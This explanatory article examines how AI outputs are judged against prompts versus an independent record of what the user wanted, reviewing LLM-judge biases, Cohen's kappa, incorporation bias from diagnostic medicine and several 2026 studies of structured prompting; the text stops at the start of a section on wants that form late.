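# How to build an independent record of what users wanted, for judging AI outputs

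## What does it mean to judge an AI output by what the user wanted?

People steer language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by typing a request (the prompt), and the model returns text (the output). Judging an output by what the user wanted means comparing it with the user's purpose in writing the prompt, which may appear in the prompt fully, partly or hardly at all. In most evaluations, a person or a second model instead reads the prompt and the output and scores how well they match. The two methods should agree if the prompt includes everything the user cares about, but if something is missing, an output can match the prompt very well and still be of little use to the user.

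Suppose a user types "analyse the online education market". The example comes from *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) by Gang Peng, a researcher at Huizhou University in China who also runs a company that makes prompting software. The paper points out that such a request could call for anything from a five-sentence overview to a 10,000-word investment analysis. Suppose also that the user works for a small investment fund and wants two pages to help it decide whether to invest, but the prompt mentions none of this. A model might return a well-organised twelve-page survey of the industry. The user would have to start again, but a reader who had seen only the prompt would find little wrong with the survey.

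### Intent, prompt and output

The intent is what a user wanted from a request, whether or not they put it in the prompt. Here it includes the two-page length, the fund as reader and the decision the fund has to make. The five-word prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something that matters to the user. Every prompt leaves something open, and most of the gaps are harmless. This user may not care, for example, whether the report has a table. But a wrong guess about the length or the purpose spoils the result.

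A later paper, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), draws the three as a chain, I → P → O, from intent to prompt to output. If the model has only the prompt, then by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the output cannot carry more information about this user's intent than the prompt does. No model, however capable, can work out from those five words that there is a fund. Peng offers the chain as an analogy and measures none of the quantities in it. The chain also assumes that the prompt is the only route from user to model, which stops being true once an assistant keeps a memory of earlier conversations or can read the user's files.

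A model can still guess what the user wanted, and the guess is often good. Peng contrasts the market analysis with a request for a Tokyo itinerary, by which nearly everyone means three to five days, the popular sights and some practical tips. Knowing what most people want is enough for the itinerary but not for the market analysis, since investors, students and people who run online schools could all type the same sentence.

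Prompt-based alignment means getting a model to serve a user's intent through the wording of the prompt, without further training. Some people testing whether it works compare prompt formats. Peng, for instance, tested whether requests laid out under eight headings (what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and in what tone) do better than one plain sentence. Others hold the prompt fixed and compare which model serves the user's intent best. Developers also want models that act on what users mean. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted the model to serve both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. They trained the model rather than rewording prompts, but their evaluation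 also needed somebody to decide whether an output gave the user what the user wanted.

### How evaluators score outputs

The oldest way to judge an output is to ask people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, rated overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the output satisfied a constraint given in the instruction. This is slow and costs money, so many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a large language model that applies a given set of criteria to another model's output. Some judges pick the better of two outputs, while others score a single output on a scale. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, cites the result that made the practice credible, which is that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general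 chat tasks.

Either kind of rater usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each grade. In health settings, experts write the criteria. Peng's rubric for market reports, travel guides and similar documents runs from 1 to 5. An output earns a 5 if its audience, purpose, depth and format all match what the user needed. It earns a 3 if it completes the task but heads in the wrong direction, such as giving a literary essay to a user who needed a framework for a decision.

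To apply a rubric like that, a judge has to know what the user needed, and evaluations differ in how the judge is meant to find out. For one-sentence prompts, Peng told the judge to infer the most likely intent from the context. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reprints a judge instruction with a separate block for the user's intent before the conversation history. If that block is filled in, a judge can mark the twelve-page survey down for being ten pages too long for the fund without first having to guess that there is a fund.

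LLM judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, and their verdicts can change with the order in which two answers appear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the stronger judges in its panel still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. In the experiments of *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Averaging many runs of one judge will therefore reduce some noise but won't remove that judge's biases.

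Medical researchers have long faced a related problem in judging how good a new diagnostic test is. They compare its results with a reference standard (the older name is "gold standard"), a separate determination of whether each patient has the condition. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, an article on a guideline for writing abstracts of systematic reviews of test accuracy studies, describes such studies as working this way. Evaluators of language models also use reference standards, most easily where a question has a correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators and LLM judges both scored answers by comparing them with a ground-truth answer that the researchers already had.

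Nobody can look up the correct analysis of the online education market, but a judge could instead compare an output with a record of what this user wanted. A gold intent is such a record, made independently of both the prompt and the output, and used as the reference standard for judging outputs. An intent card is a gold intent written out for one task as a list of items that a judge can check one by one. The fund's card would obviously include "no longer than two pages". An intent-referenced score measures how well an output fits the gold intent, while a prompt-referenced score measures how well it fits the prompt that produced it.

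### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

A record of a user's intent can be wrong, and so can a score based on it. Measurement theory distinguishes two kinds of error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the theory to LLM judges, ties reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction. For records of intent, reliability is how closely repeated or independent labels agree with each other, and validity is how closely the labels match what the user wanted.

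Suppose five people read the market prompt and all conclude that a student needs help with an essay. Their labels are perfectly reliable but wrong, and nobody could tell from the labels alone. Psychologists faced this problem early because they wanted to test for things nobody can verify directly, such as personality. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), that work led to formal methods for assessing whether a test measures what it should. Intent is a slightly easier case than personality because at least one person, the user, can speak about it with some authority.

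Reliability is much easier to compute than validity, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Two raters who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, and kappa takes that into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

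In an example from Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians each sort the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they differ on 3, so p_o is 17/20 = 0.85. The first obstetrician calls 30% abnormal and the second calls 45% abnormal. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, which means the two disagree about 0.31 times as often as they would by chance.

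The correction for chance agreement grows when one label dominates, because two raters who both give that label to nearly every case will usually agree even if they can't tell the cases apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a study in which the judge and the experts agreed on 80% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.59.

However, a raw agreement percentage and a kappa are comparable only if they cover the same cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat comparisons with human verdicts, has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but their 85% excludes items that humans called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. At their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement across all items would give a kappa of about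 0.78, so most of the drop must come from the ties. The general advice to report kappa still holds.

Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. The most repeatable judge in their study, a small model named Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. It also chose the answer in one of the two positions 19 percentage points more often than an even split. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its choices would not depend on the content of the answers.

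High agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is better evidence than consistency alone, and in the healthcare review the median agreement with experts was 83%. How useful this agreement is depends on what the raters knew. A physician can recognise a wrong dose without having met the person who asked, but a rater couldn't tell from expertise in education markets that this user had a small fund and room for two pages.

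### Labellers who did not write the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues saw this problem in their own data. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI customers using a web page for trying out the company's models. The contractors who judged the outputs had never met those customers. They were told to infer the prompt writer's intent as well as they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Labelling by someone who has to infer the intent is called third-party annotation, as opposed to first-party annotation by the person who had the intent.

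The paper's evaluation section states that what a user intended could differ from what a labeller thought the user intended, because "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". The discussion section adds that labellers could not see the context in which a prompt or its output would appear, and that the work aligned the model to the "inferred user intention" for simplicity.

The paper does not measure how large the divergence was, so the passage is a caution, not proof that the labellers misjudged what users wanted. The agreement figures do not settle the question either, because they measure reliability, not validity. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. Only the customers could have supplied a check on validity, and they took no part in the labelling.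 The rule about skipping unclear prompts also removes some of the requests on which a labeller's guess and a user's intent would be most likely to differ.

### Where the phrase "external gold-intent benchmark" comes from

The term "gold intent" comes from three papers on structured prompts that Peng posted in March 2026, each of which names the lack of such a record as a limitation of its results. The first lists a "lack of independent gold intent". The second, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), notes the absence of "an external gold-intent card", and the abstract of the third calls for future work on "external gold-intent benchmarks". "External" means that the record is separate from all the prompts being compared. "Gold" comes from "gold standard", and a benchmark would be a collection of tasks, each with its own record.

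Peng worried that the structured prompts might have scored well partly because they gave the judge more detail to check against, and not only because they conveyed the user's intent better. The admission carries some weight because Peng invented the prompt format and owns the platform that produced some of the prompts, and so had reason to prefer the more flattering explanation. The first paper proposes to fix this by writing down the gold intent for each task before constructing the competing prompts, then judging every output against that one document.

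## Why is judging an output against its own prompt circular?

A model writes its output from the prompt, and the judge then uses the same prompt to decide what the output should have contained. If the prompt left out something the user wanted, the model never received it, and the judge can't tell that it is missing. If the prompt contains details the user never cared about, the judge gives credit for those too. The score depends on how well the output fits the prompt, without any check that the prompt describes what the user wanted.

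### What a judge can learn about the user

A judge who reads the output as well as the prompt may well learn something about the online education market, but learns nothing more about this user, because the model had only the prompt to work from.

Information theory makes this exact. Mutual information, written MI(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. With I, P and O standing for intent, prompt and output as before, a judge who has read both texts knows this much about the intent:

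MI(I; P, O) = MI(I; P) + MI(I; O | P) = MI(I; P)

MI(I; O | P) measures how much information the output O adds about the intent I once the prompt P is known. It is zero whenever the model worked from the prompt alone. In that case, by the data processing inequality, a score S that the judge computes from the prompt and output cannot carry more information about the intent than the prompt does.

A judge also has a general idea of what people who write such prompts tend to want, but this doesn't tell it what a particular user wanted. Suppose ten people type "analyse the online education market". Four are students who want an overview, three are investors and three run online schools. The model writes the students' overview. A judge who sees only the prompt and the output has to give the same verdict all ten times. If it decides that the output fits, it is wrong for six people, and if it decides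 that the output doesn't fit, it is wrong for the four students. If the judge somehow knew the proportions, it could give a middling score to reflect that 40% of these people would be satisfied, but that would be a fair estimate only for the group, not for any one person in it.

The inequality also applies to prompts that a model has expanded. Peng's company, Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, offers a tool that takes one sentence from a user and has a language model fill in the other seven headings. The chain is then I → P → P′ → O, where P′ is the expanded prompt. P′ contains no more information about the user than the original sentence unless the user reads and corrects it, which Peng's tool allows. Expansion can still improve the output, since the model's guesses may suit many people and a model may write better from a plan. But a judge who mistakes the expanded prompt for the user's own words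 will treat those guesses as what the user wanted.

### When the judge and the model guess alike

In the example of the ten people, if the judge and the model each had to pick one intent, both would sensibly pick the students', because it is the most common. The judge would then give full marks to an overview that disappoints six people in ten, because it made the same guess as the model. Language models learn from much the same text, so their guesses are likely to match often.

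The scores in Peng's first study are consistent with this but don't prove it. DeepSeek-V3 was both the judge and one of the three models that wrote the outputs. On bare one-sentence prompts, it gave its own outputs an average of 4.933 out of 5 for serving the user's intent, against 4.150 for Qwen-Max and 3.950 for Kimi. Peng attributes the gap to the known tendency of judges to favour their own text. The same gap would appear if DeepSeek wrote and judged with the same picture of the typical user, or if its answers were better. When Peng left DeepSeek's outputs out of the comparison between prompts, the advantage of structured prompts grew. Leaving them out removes the self-preference, but DeepSeek's scores may still rest on the same guesses about users as the other two models' outputs.

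### Incorporation bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have faced a similar circularity in evaluating diagnostic tests. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look better than it is unless researchers interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other. They thought that avoiding this error and a related one in choosing patients might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests of the time.

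Incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated (the index test) is part of the reference standard used to decide who has the disease. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that this bias raises both sensitivity, the probability that a patient with the disease tests positive, and specificity, the probability that a patient without it tests negative. Both rise without the test getting any better, because having the disease is partly defined as having a positive test.

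Kohn and colleagues give several cases, including a study that reported how well troponin T, a blood protein, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the researchers had defined by a raised troponin T. In another study, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure after reading their charts, including their chest X-rays. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave a lot of weight to heart size.

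People who use QUADAS, a checklist for grading studies of diagnostic accuracy, check for this problem by judging whether "the index test did not form part of the reference standard" (wording as reprinted in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*).

An experiment that compares ways of writing prompts is testing the prompts. If the judge also uses each prompt to decide what its output should have been, the prompt is the reference standard too, and the experiment would fail the QUADAS item. When an experiment instead compares models on a fixed set of prompts, the prompts are not under test, and the judge uses the same reference for every model. That reference is still incomplete, and the models and the judge may misread it in the same way.

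Dentistry has an example of this second problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the correct answers came from people reading the same images as the AI, and in one more the source was unclear. If a lesion does not show up on an X-ray, the dentist and the AI will both miss it, and the study will count their agreement as a success. The review found no case in which the AI's result had influenced the human label, so this was not incorporation bias in the strict sense.

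One commercial system reached a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays. The same family of systems reached 47.9% when the reference was a three-dimensional scan, read by two specialists who did not know the X-ray results. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth and the second covered 339, from different patients, so Alkhattab and Bokhary present the comparison as an illustration and do not attribute the whole difference to the reference.

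The two problems need different remedies. Keeping the human readers from seeing the AI's result prevents incorporation bias. But those readers still can't see a lesion that the image doesn't show, so the reference for it has to come from information the AI never had. Similarly, a person who reads only the five-word market prompt and writes down the presumed intent before seeing any output won't be swayed by the output, but still won't know about the fund.

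According to Kohn and colleagues, an imperfect reference makes a test look worse than it is if their errors are independent, but can make it look better if the errors tend to occur on the same patients. Likewise, a judge who guesses wrongly about what the user wanted will mark down some good outputs if the model guessed differently, and will pass bad ones if the model made the same wrong guess.

### A worked example

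The fund's intent card might have four items: the document is about the online education market, is no longer than two pages, is written for a small investment fund, and helps the fund decide whether to invest. Three prompts could produce an output.

The first is the bare five-word prompt, for which the model returns the twelve-page survey. The prompt's only requirement is an analysis of the market, so the survey meets 1 requirement out of 1. It also meets one item on the card.

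For the second, an AI tool expands the five words under Peng's eight headings. It guesses that the readers are executives at an education company who are planning to enter the market. It adds a global scope, data from the past two years, a standard framework for analysing competition, a length of 3,000 words and a formal tone. The model follows all of this, so the output meets all 8 requirements, but it still meets only one item on the card.

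The user writes the third prompt with some care and includes all four items. The output gets the topic, the reader and the decision right but runs to three pages.

| Prompt | Requirements in the prompt met | Items on the intent card met |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Expanded by AI | 8 of 8 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Written out by the user | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

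Scoring each output against its own prompt ranks the third output last, even though it is the only one that would have saved the user any work. It lost marks because the user had told the model about the page limit. This scoring also makes the expanded prompt look like the safest choice, because a perfect score on eight requirements is more impressive than a perfect score on one.

### Full marks for asking for nothing

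Peng's first study contains a close counterpart to the first row of that table. Peng wrote 60 tasks in Chinese: 20 in business analysis, 20 in technical explanation and 20 in travel planning. Each task had three versions. One was a bare request of 5 to 15 words, one set out the eight headings in JSON (a data format meant for software), and one turned the headings into ordinary prose. Three models answered every version, producing 540 outputs, and DeepSeek-V3 scored each output from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

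One criterion was constraint adherence, or how well the output obeyed the constraints in the prompt. All 180 outputs from bare prompts scored exactly 5, while the prose versions averaged 4.467 and the JSON versions 3.139. Peng recognised that the perfect scores were meaningless, since a prompt without constraints gives the model nothing to violate. These scores still raised the bare prompts' average over the five conventional criteria to 4.838, against 4.527 for the prose versions.

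Peng's sixth criterion, goal alignment, was meant to solve this by measuring whether the output served the user's actual intent. The prose outputs scored higher on it than the bare ones (4.606 against 4.344), a moderate difference that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Only 5 of 180 prose outputs received a 3, the mark for a completed task that heads in the wrong direction, compared with 41 of 180 bare outputs.

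However, the judge had no record of anyone's intent. It received the prompt and the output, and the instruction that Peng reprints told it to infer the most likely intent for simple prompts and to "check if output matches explicit specifications" for structured ones. So the study compared the two averages as if they were on the same scale, although the average for simple prompts measures fit to the judge's guess and the average for structured prompts measures fit to a written list. Peng proposed a common gold intent to remove this difference. Peng hid the names of the conditions from the judge, but the judge could almost certainly tell them apart, because a bare sentence looks nothing like a page of specifications.

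One of Peng's examples shows why the source of a prompt's details matters. The task was to design an experiment on psychological training for firefighters. The bare prompt produced a generic template, which scored 3. The structured prompt specified a team of 25 at an emergency command centre, three 60-minute sessions a week and a budget of 80,000 yuan, and its output scored 5. The judge would give that output a 5 wherever the details came from. The score reflects a real improvement for a real person if the head of that team supplied them, but if a model or the researcher made them up, it shows only that a model can follow instructions.

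The results also varied by subject. Structured prompts scored higher in business (4.500 against 3.817) and technical explanation (4.783 against 4.417), but lower in travel (4.533 against 4.800). Peng attributes the travel result to the details that structured prompts added, because the judge took marks off outputs that missed minor ones. This is plausible, but it makes the gains elsewhere harder to interpret. If travel guides lost marks for missing details that no traveller had asked for, business reports may have gained marks for including unrequested details.

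### Full marks for details that a model added

The second study, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, repeated the experiment in Chinese, English and Japanese, with 2,160 outputs. It added a fourth kind of prompt, in which a model expanded the bare sentence into about 1,000 words and nobody reviewed the result. The judge again inferred the intent behind bare prompts, but checked outputs from structured prompts against the written specification.

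In Chinese, both kinds of structured prose averaged higher than bare prompts on goal alignment, although for the AI-expanded kind the difference fell just short of significance. In English and Japanese the order reversed. Bare English prompts averaged 4.489, compared with 4.228 for specifications written by hand and 4.233 for those expanded by AI. In Japanese the figures were 4.639, 4.439 and 4.389. So checking outputs against a longer list does not always favour the longer prompt. A list gives the model more chances to earn credit and also more chances to fail, and which effect wins may depend on the language, the models and the strictness of the judge. Incorporation bias in medicine is at least predictable in its direction. Here a researcher cannot even assume that the true benefit is smaller than the measured one. (The bare prompts also ran at a setting that makes outputs more random,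 so the comparison is not clean in any case.)

Hand-written and AI-expanded specifications scored about the same in all three languages, with differences of 0.11 or less. Peng calls this the study's most practically significant finding, because it suggests that a user who types one sentence can do as well as an expert who fills in every heading. The data processing inequality suggests another reading. Expanding a sentence cannot add information about what the user wanted, so hand-written specifications that contained a real user's wishes should have scored somewhat higher on a measure of intent. But Peng had made up the tasks, so neither version recorded a real user's wishes. A judge that rewards outputs for following a specification would score the two versions alike, whoever wrote them. As Peng acknowledges, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, also expanded the prompts, wrote a third of the outputs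 and judged all of them.

The third study was larger, with 3,240 outputs from three American companies' models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peng compared the AI-expanded version of the eight headings with two popular prompt templates, CO-STAR (context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format) and RISEN (role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing constraints). The three formats averaged 4.930, 4.978 and 4.983 on goal alignment, compared with 4.463 for bare prompts. Peng concludes that breaking a request into parts helps, whichever parts are used, but warns that scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences to show.

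The paper gives two accounts of what the judge saw, and the meaning of the scores depends on which is right. According to the methods section, the judge received the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of the output. If that is right, every format was judged against the same reference and the comparison between them was fair. But the reference was only one sentence long, so the scores measure how well the outputs suited the judge's idea of a typical user. In the limitations section, Peng writes that structured outputs were also evaluated "against richer explicit specifications". If that is right, the study has the same flaw as the first two studies.

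The results give mixed evidence about whether the judge saw the expanded prompt. GPT-4o did unusually badly on AI-expanded prompts in Japanese, and Peng explains that the judge noted missing figures and visual elements that the prompt had explicitly requested, which suggests that the judge had seen the expanded version. But the reversal on travel tasks disappeared, with bare prompts averaging 4.611 and expanded ones 4.972, as one might expect if the judge no longer held travel guides to the added details. The models had changed too, so neither result is conclusive. Peng has released the data and analysis code, and the exact instruction to the judge would show which prompt it saw.

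The cut at 8,000 characters causes a separate problem. That is roughly 1,300 English words, while the tasks called for up to 3,000. A judge that sees only the beginning of a long document can't measure how far the document exceeds a two-page limit.

### What users said about the expanded prompts

Two small surveys come closer to avoiding this circularity, because users judged the results of their own requests. In the first, Peng asked 20 people who already used the tool how many follow-up messages they typically needed before and after adopting it. The averages were 3.33 before and 1.13 after. These figures are weak evidence of any effect, because the respondents had chosen to use the tool and were estimating from memory. Peng calls the survey preliminary.

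In the third study, 50 people each brought a real task and tried it three times with the AI model they normally used. They first typed one sentence, then submitted the tool's expanded prompt unchanged, and finally submitted that prompt with their own corrections. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 out of 5 to 3.66 and then to 4.04. Everyone followed the steps in the same order, so some of the rise must come from practice and from thinking about the task longer. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation.

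The corrections are more informative than the satisfaction scores. Only 16 of the 50 said that the expansion needed no changes, while 25 adjusted one or two headings and 9 adjusted three or more. Peng emphasises that 82% needed to adjust no more than two, but 68% found at least one heading that did not match what they wanted. If a judge had compared an output with the uncorrected prompt, it would have rewarded the output for getting that heading wrong.

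The surveys give Peng's main claim some support. Expanding the prompt raised satisfaction by 0.50 among these users and the judge's goal alignment score by 0.47 in the main experiment. The match may be a coincidence, because the tasks, models and people were all different and some unknown part of the users' gain came from practice. Still, it suggests that the benefit Peng measured is not purely a product of the scoring. The average scores differed more than the gains did, with users giving unmodified expansions 3.66 and the judge giving them 4.93.

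### Scoring against a fuller prompt

A fourth study, Peng's (2026) *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, partly avoids this circularity by checking outputs against something the model did not receive. Peng started with 30 complete prompts, each with all eight headings, and made seven shorter versions of each by removing every heading except the task, one at a time. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs.

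DeepSeek-V3 scored each output twice. It first gave an overall mark from 1 to 5 for alignment with the user's goal, without being told that anything was missing. It then compared the output with the complete prompt, heading by heading, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A weighted sum of these marks gave a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In one business task, Peng removed the heading specifying two methods of analysis. The output used neither method but received 5 overall and 0.6 for fidelity.

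In Chinese, 25.7% of the 1,440 outputs received a perfect overall mark but a fidelity score below 0.8. In English, 58.6% of the 634 outputs with both scores did. The overall mark could hardly have distinguished good outputs from bad ones, since 84.7% of the Chinese outputs received a 5.

Peng then asked two people to score 60 of the outputs. They gave an average of 3.12 to 25 outputs that had low fidelity but a perfect overall mark of 5 from the judge. They gave an average of 3.90 to 15 outputs with a perfect mark and high fidelity, so they were about a point stricter than the judge even when little was missing. Missing details might therefore explain only 0.78 points of the nearly two-point gap on the low-fidelity outputs, which is less than half.

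The two raters' overall marks also agreed about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.006. If Peng used the ordinary form of kappa, a 3 against a 4 counts as a full disagreement, so some of the disagreements may have been only one point apart. The raters agreed better on the heading-by-heading scores, where the correlation between their rankings was 0.478. This is some evidence that separate items are easier to judge consistently than an overall impression. Both raters were research collaborators, one already familiar with the eight headings. Neither was the person who wanted the document, so their scores are much weaker evidence of how satisfied a user would have been.

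The complete prompt in the published example came from Peng's own tool, though Peng treats it as the user's specification. It asks for a five-day guide to New York for first-time and returning tourists, solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends. The guide must cover 15 to 20 major attractions and 10 to 15 restaurants in 3,000 to 4,000 words. Probably no single traveller wanted all of that. Measuring an output against this prompt shows how much of the tool's specification the output still met when one heading was removed.

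The design therefore removes only part of the circularity. The reference is separate from the seven shortened prompts, so the judge can detect that an output lacks a detail the model's prompt never mentioned. But the reference is identical to the eighth prompt, the complete version, so outputs from that prompt are still judged against their own instructions. No user has confirmed that the removed details mattered. Peng, whose company makes the tool, also acknowledges in the third study that no independent party took part in any stage of that work.

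### What prompt-referenced scores are good for

Prompt-referenced scores are still useful for measuring instruction following, which developers have good reasons to do. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs and the model writes five, a judge needs only the prompt and the output to see that the model failed to follow an instruction. Alkhattab and Bokhary make the same concession about dental X-rays. Expert readings of an image are an adequate reference for a system described as finding what is visible in the image, but not for one described as detecting disease. Likewise, the constraint adherence scores in Peng's first study are reasonable measures of how well outputs follow the prompt, as long as nobody uses them to compare prompts with different numbers of constraints.

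Prompt-referenced scores can also come close to measuring intent for requests like the Tokyo itinerary. If 95 of 100 people who ask for one want the usual sights, a judge who assumes they all do will be wrong about only five. Building a separate record of each user's intent would take extra work here and change few scores. Some researchers narrow the range of possible intents by giving the judge extra context about the user, which in effect supplies part of the missing record.

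The dimension-level study gives a rough idea of how much this varies. After removing a heading, Peng counted how often the fidelity score stayed at 0.7 or above. It did in 51.4% of travel cases, 22.7% of business cases and 20.5% of technical cases. Models were least able to make up for a missing "who" heading, with the score staying that high in 15.6% of cases. This fits the fund example, where what the user wanted depended mostly on who the reader was, and the prompt contained no clue to that.

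But a high score does not show that a request is unambiguous. The bare travel prompts in Peng's first study averaged 4.800, which could mean that travellers want much the same thing, or that the judge and the models share the same assumptions about travellers. When Peng later removed the "where" heading from travel prompts, outputs stayed above the threshold 85% of the time. Yet two other models, given only the task titles and subject areas, rated that heading's content as predictable in just 10% of cases. A plausible default was often enough to score well, even where the specific detail was hard to guess. Only information from the travellers can show whether the default would also have satisfied them.

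## Which of a user's wants should the reference record, and at what moment?

Before questioning the travellers or the manager of the small fund, a researcher has to decide what to ask them. The manager typed an instruction, had a certain kind of document in mind, and needed the document to make a decision. The manager also has habits that apply to every report, and interests, such as not losing the fund's money, that may conflict with the rest. An output can satisfy one of these and fail another. The manager also may not have known the answers to all of the researcher's questions when typing the prompt.

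### From the instruction to the user's interests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six answers to the larger question of what an AI system ought to align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those their behaviour points to), informed preferences (those they would have if rational and well informed), interests, and values.

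Gabriel finds a drawback in each. Following instructions to the letter can end badly, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Expressed intentions are a better guide, but a person can intend something harmful or act on a mistake. Behaviour is hard to interpret because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. Informed preferences correct for mistakes, but somebody has to work out what the person would have wanted, and observation alone isn't enough to do that. Most people agree on the core of a person's interests, such as health and security, but an act such as theft can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. To use values, somebody has to decide whose values count. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the six.

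An evaluator who compares prompts has a narrower question, which is whether the user got what they wanted from one request. Five levels are enough for that:

- The literal instruction is what the words of the prompt ask for.
- The immediate desire is the kind of output the user has in mind.
- The final goal is what the user means to do with the output.
- Standing preferences carry over from one request to the next.
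- The user's interests are whatever would be good for the user, wanted or not.

The quality of a market report seldom depends on the user's values. Those values would also be hard to write down, since Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024).

Suppose a model returns a tidy two-page brief for the fund on the size of the online education market, its growth and its five largest companies. The brief omits the risks of investing and gives no sources.

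| Level | What it comes to in this case | Does the brief pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | An analysis of the online education market | Yes |
| Immediate desire | A two-page analysis written for a small fund | Yes |
| Final goal | Grounds for deciding whether to invest | No, the risks are missing |
| Standing preference | A source for every figure | No |
| Interests | Not putting too much of the fund into one sector | The brief alone can't settle it |

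This brief would count as a success if a study recorded only the user's immediate desire, but as a failure if it recorded only the final goal. A three-page brief that explained the risks well would get the opposite results.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to stop

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide what a model should infer from a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", which are unstated standards that a response should meet. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The same person probably doesn't want the code switched to a different programming language,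 but might not mention this even when describing their goals.

A record built by asking users may miss some standing preferences, because they are so obvious to the people who hold them that they come to mind only when an output goes against them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first in its list of five core values. A new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Such history is evidence of standing preferences, but according to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models should not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details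 of a request.

Both companies also warn their models against relying too much on guesses about what users want. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. In a Model Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks models to consider how a user might feel on reflection, for instance about sending an angry email, and to raise the point when appropriate. But if a model predicts that the user will change their mind, it should not act as though they already have.

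These texts describe what two companies are aiming for and aren't evidence of what users want. The warning still makes sense for a reference record. If a researcher thinks the fund should spread its money more widely and puts that on the card, the card records the researcher's opinion, and the score no longer measures whether the manager got what the manager wanted. A researcher who cares about users' interests can score them separately. The topic belongs on the card because the manager wants a report on online education, not because the instruction mentions it. If the manager had typed the wrong word, the card should still have the right one.

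The card therefore needs the immediate desire, the final goal and any standing preferences that bear on the task. If it recorded only the immediate desire, the brief that omits the risks would pass. If it recorded only the final goal, the judge would have to work out what helps a fund decide, and might reasonably conclude that twelve thorough pages help more than two.

### Wants that form late

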